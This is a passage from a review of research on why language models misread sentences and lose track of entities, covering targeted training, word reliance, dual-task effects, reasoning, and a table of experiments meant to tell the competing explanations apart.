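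Targeted training also made T5 nearly perfect on the boxes task when the texts resembled those in its training. The published abstract of *Entity Tracking in Language Models* reports that it also had some success with new objects and longer series of operations. A version of T5 that had never been trained on ordinary text did much worse after the same targeted training and nearly always answered that the box was empty. The targeted training evidently built on something T5 had already learned from ordinary text, which also counts against the view that text lacks what models need.

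This explanation is hard to confirm because rare constructions are usually complicated as well. "It was not the case that the farmer didn't own a cow" is both unusual and hard to follow. Zhu and colleagues considered this possibility and added "in fact" partly to make the double negation easier to process, but that phrase has its own associations. Targeted training can't settle the matter either if the test resembles the training, because a model may have learned only how to answer that kind of question.

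### Reliance on particular words

A fifth explanation is that models learn which words usually go with which interpretation and rely too little on structure. If so, their answers should change when the wording changes, even if the structure and meaning stay the same. The best evidence is the effects of "in fact" and "either" on Zhu and colleagues' models, though frequency could explain part of these effects.

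Two results count against a general version of this explanation. In Drożdż and Heilbron's stories, replacing the objects' names with nonsense words made the texts at least 10¹⁷ times less probable, but accuracy changed by no more than three percentage points. Text-davinci-003 did nearly as well on the boxes task when the examples in its prompt used different objects and different phrases for the operations. Its scores fell slightly when more than two operations had affected the box.

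Neither test changed words like "not", "every" and "or", on which Zhu and colleagues' sentences depend. Relying on a word is a mistake only when the word should make no difference. A model that responds to the difference between "a farmer" and "every farmer" is following the rule.

### Limited resources

People rely more on plausibility when they have less attention to spare. Told that "The cocktail blended the bartender", a distracted listener may come away thinking that the bartender blended the cocktail. Emura and Sugawara (2026), in *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models*, tested whether a second task has the same effect on models. They inserted sums between the words of a sentence, producing text such as "The 2 cocktail + blended 3 =". There were three conditions:

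- The model read the sentence without sums and answered a question about it.
- It read the sentence with sums, ignored them and answered the question.
- It solved the sums and then answered the question.

Comparing the second condition with the third separates the effect of the extra task from that of the jumbled text. The researchers measured how much more accurate a model was on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, and whether this gap grew:

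D = (plausible − implausible)solving − (plausible − implausible)ignoring

In their human experiment, the gap was 6.4 percentage points when people solved the sums and 3.5 when they ignored them, so D was 2.9 points. Only 14 people remained after exclusions, too few for a statistical test, but the direction of the difference agrees with earlier studies of people.

Three of the seven models behaved similarly. GPT-4o became less accurate on implausible sentences when it had to solve the sums, in four of the six constructions the researchers analysed. OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini showed the same tendency but still got nearly everything right. The errors were most common when the nouns and verb would make sense without the grammatical words. "The chef sent the friend to the gift", for instance, contains "chef", "sent", "friend" and "gift" in a plausible order. GPT-4o also often misread passives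 like "The bartender was blended by the cocktail".

For GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 and Gemma 3, ignoring the sums hurt performance about as much as solving them, so the jumbled text alone may explain the harm. Even GPT-4o's result has a possible explanation besides "limited resources". If the model solves the sums first, there may be more text between the sentence and its answer, and the condition in which it ignored the sums does not control for that.

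Models do not have the memory limits that people have. Oh and Linzen point out that a transformer keeps a representation of every word in its context window, and that these representations do not fade. Transformers are also much less likely than people to accept sentences such as "The keys on the table is rusty", in which a nearby noun interferes with agreement. If models do lack a resource, it is more likely to be the amount of computation they can do before they answer.

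The errors in this experiment are also the opposite of what we would expect from step 4. Grammar determines who blended whom, but the models erred because they relied on world knowledge instead.

### What later training and reasoning change

Later training has its clearest effect on how well models answer questions. Drożdż and Heilbron compared versions of OLMo 2 before and after training on instructions. This training improved the models' answers about where an object was by up to 52.4 percentage points, but it did not improve their choice between two continuations. The 1-billion-parameter model's score on that choice fell from 88.5% to 78.0%. This suggests that the models already had much of the information before this training and learned to express it during the training.

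Bender and Koller's argument applies less directly to chatbots than to a model trained only on text, because chatbots also learn from feedback. Kim and Schuster make the same point about models trained on code.

Step-by-step reasoning can greatly improve tracking. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, asked the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.8 for the order of five items after two rearrangements. Without visible reasoning it was right 3 times out of 100, typically copying the latest rearrangement, but it was right 96 times when it wrote out the steps. It was also right in all 50 tests with 32 rearrangements, but in only one of four with 256.

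In November 2026, Lee also tested ten models on documents in which five people swapped rooms 1,000 times. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol got all five documents right by reasoning. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 got four right, Grok 4.7 got one, and the other four models got none. Sonnet typically used about 28 tokens of reasoning per swap, probably enough to write down most of what had changed.

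In a second version, models only had to list the swaps, and a simple program applied them in order. All seven models that Lee tested both ways listed every swap correctly and so got all five documents right, including the four that had got none right by reasoning. Two much smaller models, with 4 billion parameters each, got only three right, although they misread at most two of about 5,000 swaps. Lee's company was testing its own method, and five documents is a small sample. Still, the comparison shows unusually clearly that the models could read each swap but could not always combine a thousand of them.

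Reasoning probably helps because it lets a model do more computation before it answers and puts a record of the discourse into the text, where the model can look it up. Tang and colleagues add that the useful signal about which box an object has left gets weaker as the text gets longer, and reasoning divides the work into shorter stretches.

The room swaps involved no pronouns with several possible antecedents, no ellipsis and no implicature. Reasoning did not help models interpret ellipsis in Hwang's study, and it made many of Kou's models interpret "some" more literally. A missing record or a lack of calculation therefore probably did not cause those errors. Rarity or the wording of the question could still explain the ellipsis results, and literal answers about "some" may not be errors at all.

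### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Several causes may operate at once, so the best experiments change one possible cause and hold the others constant. Many of these experiments require access to a model's internal numbers or control over its training, which limits them to open models. The table gives one experiment for each pair of explanations.

| Explanations | Experiment | What the results would favour |
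|---|---|---|
| Intentions or record | After a long conversation, give the model a written summary of the facts and ask why someone made a remark | Errors remain: intentions. Errors disappear: record |
| Intentions or unused information | Where the model's answer is wrong, probe for the speaker's purpose and strengthen any signal | No signal: intentions. A stronger signal corrects the answer: unused information |
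| Intentions or rarity | Add many ordinary texts with one rare construction to the training | Errors remain: intentions. Errors disappear: rarity |
| Intentions or words | Keep "Some students passed" and vary how many papers the teacher has marked, then keep the facts and reword the sentence | The number of papers has no effect: intentions. The rewording has an effect: words |
| Intentions or resources | Ask about a speaker's purpose in a very short exchange and allow unlimited reasoning | Errors remain: intentions. Errors disappear: resources |
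| Record or unused information | Probe for the contents of every box when the model's answer is wrong | Probes fail: record. Probes succeed: unused information |
| Record or rarity | Vary the number of changes and the frequency of the construction independently | Errors increase with changes: record. Errors increase with rarity: rarity |
| Record or words | Replace "not" and "remove" with invented words that the prompt defines, in texts with one change and with ten | Errors only with ten changes: record. Errors even with one: words |
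| Record or resources | Add a second task but keep an up-to-date summary in view | Errors disappear: record. Errors remain: resources |
| Unused information or rarity | Probe a model before and after training on a few examples of a rare construction | Only the answers improve: unused information. The probe's accuracy improves too: rarity |
| Unused information or words | Find a change of wording that alters the answer but not the meaning, and probe both versions | Probes find the correct reading in both: unused information. In only one: words |
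| Unused information or resources | Probe for the correct reading while the model does a second task | The reading is still there: unused information. It is gone: resources |
| Rarity or words | Train on a rare construction with one set of words and test with another | The improvement carries over: rarity. It does not: words |
| Rarity or resources | Compare rare and common constructions of equal length, with and without a second task | Only rare ones cause errors, even without the task: rarity. Both cause errors, but only with it: resources |
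| Words or resources | Reword sentences without changing their structure, with and without a second task | Rewording always matters: words. It matters only with the second task: resources |
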